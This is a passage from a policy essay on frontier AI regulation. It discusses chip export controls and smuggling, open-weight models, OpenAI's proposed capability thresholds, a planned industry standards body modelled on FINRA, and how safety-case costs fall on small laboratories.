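Some chips would also reach people outside the law. The smuggling network described earlier moved perhaps 5,300 chips. At the speed assumed above, they would take about a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than eight weeks to reach 10^25. Smuggling on that scale is therefore a serious threat to a low threshold but only a modest one to a high threshold. Supply conditions also don't restrict a design that can run on a few hundred chips.

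The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Amodei wants it to go further. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He also wants to block Chinese companies from using data centres remotely and to crack down on distillation.

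Amodei's reasoning is largely about displacement. He says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Strong export controls would let American developers slow down with less fear that Chinese developers would overtake them. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that the controls cannot prevent this entirely. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition.

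An export ban on chips gives a Chinese developer no reason to make a safety case, because making one would not get it the chips. A government that instead supplied chips to developers whose safety cases it accepted might bring some foreign work under supervision, but it would have to trust the developers' evidence and accept that it was helping a rival.

Openly released weights escape both kinds of condition. A foreign developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose. European duties can apply to free models in principle, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there, and people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies. A condition on chips can affect the training run, but running or slightly modifying the finished model takes far less computing power.

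A government could require large hosting companies to have a safety case for any open model they offer to customers. These companies are easy to find, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires them to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot. The safety-case requirement would cover most ordinary business use, but a criminal could still run the model privately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider going further and restricting who may possess powerful models. They think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt that it would work without intensive cooperation between countries. They see a stronger case for investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic also devotes half of its framework to such measures, including better defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the capability comes from. Work can still move to another developer,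 but these measures reduce the harm it can do there, so a given displacement rate adds less to total risk.

### The same rules for every rival

When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it argued that less careful companies would set the pace of development if it stopped alone. A shared standard is meant to solve this problem. OpenAI proposed one in its November 30 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. All developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so in effect they would make safety cases at the same points.

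OpenAI's proposal grew out of an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. In support of its argument, OpenAI cites its own pause in September, which it says weakened its competitive position. The pause would have done less harm to that position if OpenAI's main rivals had been under the same obligation.

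Similarly, when Laufer and colleagues modelled two firms, both earned more under binding safety floors than without them. But they assume that a regulator can see how safe each product is. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity. InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. A company could therefore pass a threshold without its rivals being able to tell.

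The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

Starting with monitoring would be harder on new types of system that lack readable reasoning. Developers of conventional models could often monitor the model's reasoning, but developers of these new designs would need another method before passing even the first threshold. That may be the right requirement, but it puts much of the extra burden on new designs at the start. If the companies in the agreement dropped such a design and a company outside it was able to continue, the standard would push development outside the agreement even while it stopped members from undercutting one another.

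Some leading companies are planning an organisation to write shared standards. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint plan on September 15.

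FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. It has two advantages that a new AI body might lack. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker cannot avoid the rules by leaving. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

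The three AI companies appear to be planning something weaker. They first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reports that they then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

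A voluntary body of this kind could stop its members from competing by relaxing safety, as long as they all stayed. It would have no power over a laboratory that never joined, and a member that found a standard too expensive could resign. Membership might still be valuable if customers or insurers demanded it, as Pennsylvania's voluntary permit was to self-driving car companies. International coverage would need more than a voluntary body. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and ways to report incidents.

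### Who writes the standards

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, and Cohere's published safety policy is among the twelve that METR studied. In a blog post that CNA quotes, he objected that so few companies have a say in writing those rules and asked "whose interests the rules are protecting".

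Cohere competes with these companies and so has an interest in saying this, but the danger is real. Large developers know their own methods best and would probably write standards around them. A standard might require outside evaluators with the same access as employees, or continuous monitoring like OpenAI's, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the work it covers. A big company could add these to its existing systems, but a laboratory with 30 staff might have to start from nothing.

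A standard could shut out a new type of system even if cost were no obstacle. For example, if the standard required reviewers to read a model's reasoning, an agent that had learned in a simulator might fail no matter how safe it was. The companies that wrote the standard would then be protecting their own kind of product, perhaps without intending to. To avoid this, they would have to write tests for designs that they do not build and would rather not compete with.

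The usual reply to the objection about cost is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups the burden and reduce the pressure towards concentration. Anthropic's thresholds would have a similar effect. Exemptions answer most of the objection, but they also leave the exempt companies free to take up work that the rules displace from larger ones.

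Public oversight is a better answer to the complaint about who writes the rules. If a government agency had to approve each standard, a small company could argue that a standard favoured one architecture, and could appeal the rejection of its safety case. Anthropic's proposed framework includes some similar protections. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. It might also assign highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies could not pick a lenient one.

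An agency can still depend too much on the companies it oversees, because those companies employ most of the experts. Critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders want binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Binding rules would cover companies that refuse to join a private body, but large companies would lobby over the wording of those rules too.

A standards body could even help small developers if it let them use its tests at little or no charge, because their first safety cases would then cost less. Hassabis expects the industry to fund the computing needed for large-scale testing. The large members would have little commercial reason to share tests they had paid for, so a government might have to make this access a condition of approving the body.

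Most measures that block one way for development to move to less regulated developers also impose fixed costs on more small developers. Drug regulation shows how such costs can concentrate new work in the largest firms. Suppose cloud companies had to demand a full safety case before any large training run, and each safety case cost a hypothetical $30 million. That would be 30 percent of the funding of a laboratory that had raised $100 million, but less than half a percent of Safe Superintelligence's. Paying for safety cases at 20 small laboratories would cost the government $600 million, far more than the tens of millions a year that California's analysts expected an entire AI commission to cost.
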